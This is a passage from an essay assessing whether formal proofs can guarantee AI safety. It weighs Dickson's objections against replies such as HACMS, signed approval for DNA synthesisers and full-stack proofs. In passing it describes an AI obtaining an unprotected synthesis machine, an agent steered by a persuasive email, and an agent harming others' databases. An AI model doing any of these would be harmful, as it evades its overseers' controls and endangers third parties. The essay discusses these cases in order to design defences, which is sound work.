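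This objection is correct, and it applies to every derivation that uses an environment model. In the highway study, for example, the simulator's "brake" could make a car accelerate. How much the objection matters depends on how good the model is. The equations for a car's stopping distance are old and well tested, but nobody has equally good equations for how a population responds to a rumour.

Dickson's next two objections concern such cases. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect model, somebody would have to measure the body's starting state. Google researchers mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the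 map took up 1.4 petabytes. With misinformation, the maker of a chatbot can't know whether a reply will end up in a private email or a political speech. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

However, Dickson asks for more than a guarantee needs. A safety proof can use a cautious limit instead of an exact prediction. For example, a DNA synthesis machine could reject every sequence that isn't on an approved list, and proving that it does so wouldn't require simulating the body. But biologists would have to judge whether the listed sequences are safe, because the proof would show only that the machine follows the list. The machine would also reject nearly all new designs, including the new medicines people want from AI. Dickson's objection is therefore strongest where the AI is supposed to do something nobody has done before.

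Dickson also treats advocates as promising a failure rate of zero. That fits some of the claims Dickson quotes from Tegmark and Omohundro, who wrote of systems that provably can't do harm, but not Dalrymple's thesis, which calls for a limit on a probability. Still, such a limit is only as reliable as the model's probabilities, and Dickson is right that engineers would call the result an estimate.

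Dickson expected AI to help make progress with proofs, but thought it would give major support to the whole approach only with superintelligence, if at all. The prediction about proofs has held up well. The prediction about the whole approach now looks too pessimistic for software and for control problems with known physics. Kabra and colleagues' system found control envelopes by itself, though people had supplied the differential equations, and Dickson's doubts were mainly about who would supply the equations.

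The last objection is that a proof about a machine doesn't show that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof. The physical machine may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it. Dickson concludes that guarantees would require continuous physical inspection. Ammann lists the same problem among the programme's open questions.

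Some sceptics are closer to the programme's present aims. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification and favours a mix of approaches, but thinks many papers substantially over-claim.

### Designing systems so that proofs are possible

Supporters reply that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems. They can design a particular system together with its proof, which the theorems about undecidable properties don't rule out. This reply works for software, chips and controllers with simple physics. Ammann points to HACMS, an American research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board. Those proofs covered the software but not whether the helicopter would stay in the air.

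People can't redesign the human body or an electorate to make them easier to verify. Some supporters answer that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter. That is probably true, but it doesn't provide a usable world model. To model a cell starting from particle physics, scientists use approximations suited to each problem and fill the gaps with measurements, and no theorem bounds the total error.

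A more practical reply is to protect the things an attacker would need. For example, engineers could prove that a DNA synthesis machine runs only with a signed approval. They would not need to model every way in which DNA could cause harm, because people would judge the harm and the proof would cover only the signature requirement, which can be specified exactly. This works if the approvers judge well and every capable machine requires approval, since the proof does not cover an AI that obtains an unprotected machine.

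### Attacks nobody foresaw

According to an argument from 2026, a proof of correct behaviour also rules out attacks that its authors never considered. Suppose a service adds positive numbers, and its specification requires only that every answer be positive. An attacker who could run any code on the service could make it answer 0. A proof that it never answers 0 therefore rules out every attack that gives such control, without anyone having to list the possible methods.

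The reasoning is sound, and it resolves the common worry that defenders must foresee everything. But which attacks it rules out depends on the specification. If the specification requires only that the sum be positive, an attacker could still replace the right sum with another positive number. Only a full specification of addition would prevent that. A program can also leak secrets through the time it takes to run, which a specification of its answers doesn't cover.

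The proof must also describe the machine in enough detail to represent the attack. A model that assumes programs never write outside their own memory can't represent an attack that does so. The fault in Lean's runtime, which the verified compression library relied on, allowed this kind of write.

The argument also doesn't cover harm that a correctly working system does to others. An agent might send a series of harmless-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule this out, the proof would need a model of that database and of everything else the agent can reach. For a language-model agent, the dangerous input may be a persuasive email rather than injected code. A proof can show that the agent will "spend no more than the limit" whatever email it receives, but "do what the user would want" is too inexact to prove.

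### Proofs from the application down to the chip

*Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* (2026) deals with the layers beneath a program. A program depends on a programming language, a compiler and a processor, each with its own specification, and some of these are as long as a book. The essay argues that if a single proof covers all the layers, each added layer reduces the chance of specifying something wrongly.

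Suppose a program has a list of 100 items and reads the 101st. The programmer may assume that this returns a safe default value, while the compiler's specification allows anything to happen, including the removal of later safety checks. Separate proofs about the program and the compiler could both succeed despite this disagreement, but a joint proof would fail because the compiler doesn't guarantee what the program needs. If a joint proof succeeds, mistakes in the middle specifications don't affect the final theorem, so people have to trust only the top specification, the bottom one and the proof system.

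Researchers have done this for small devices. The essay describes an internet-controlled light bulb with one proof for all its digital parts, and a garage-door opener whose proof covers the software, including the cryptography that lets only the owner open the door. Hickey's project, which ran from application software to a processor design, had a similar aim on a larger scale. The reply is convincing for such systems, and this approach would have helped with the fault beneath the compression library.

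The bottom specification still describes ideal hardware. The essay acknowledges that real AI agents may have to run on uncertain or even hostile platforms, but leaves that objection for later. The top specification is a bigger problem for Dalrymple's original goal because it involves the outside world. A joint proof for the drug depot could cover the ordering software, the compiler and the chip without anyone having to read the specifications between them, but it wouldn't show whether the stock falls in 33% of weeks or in 40%.
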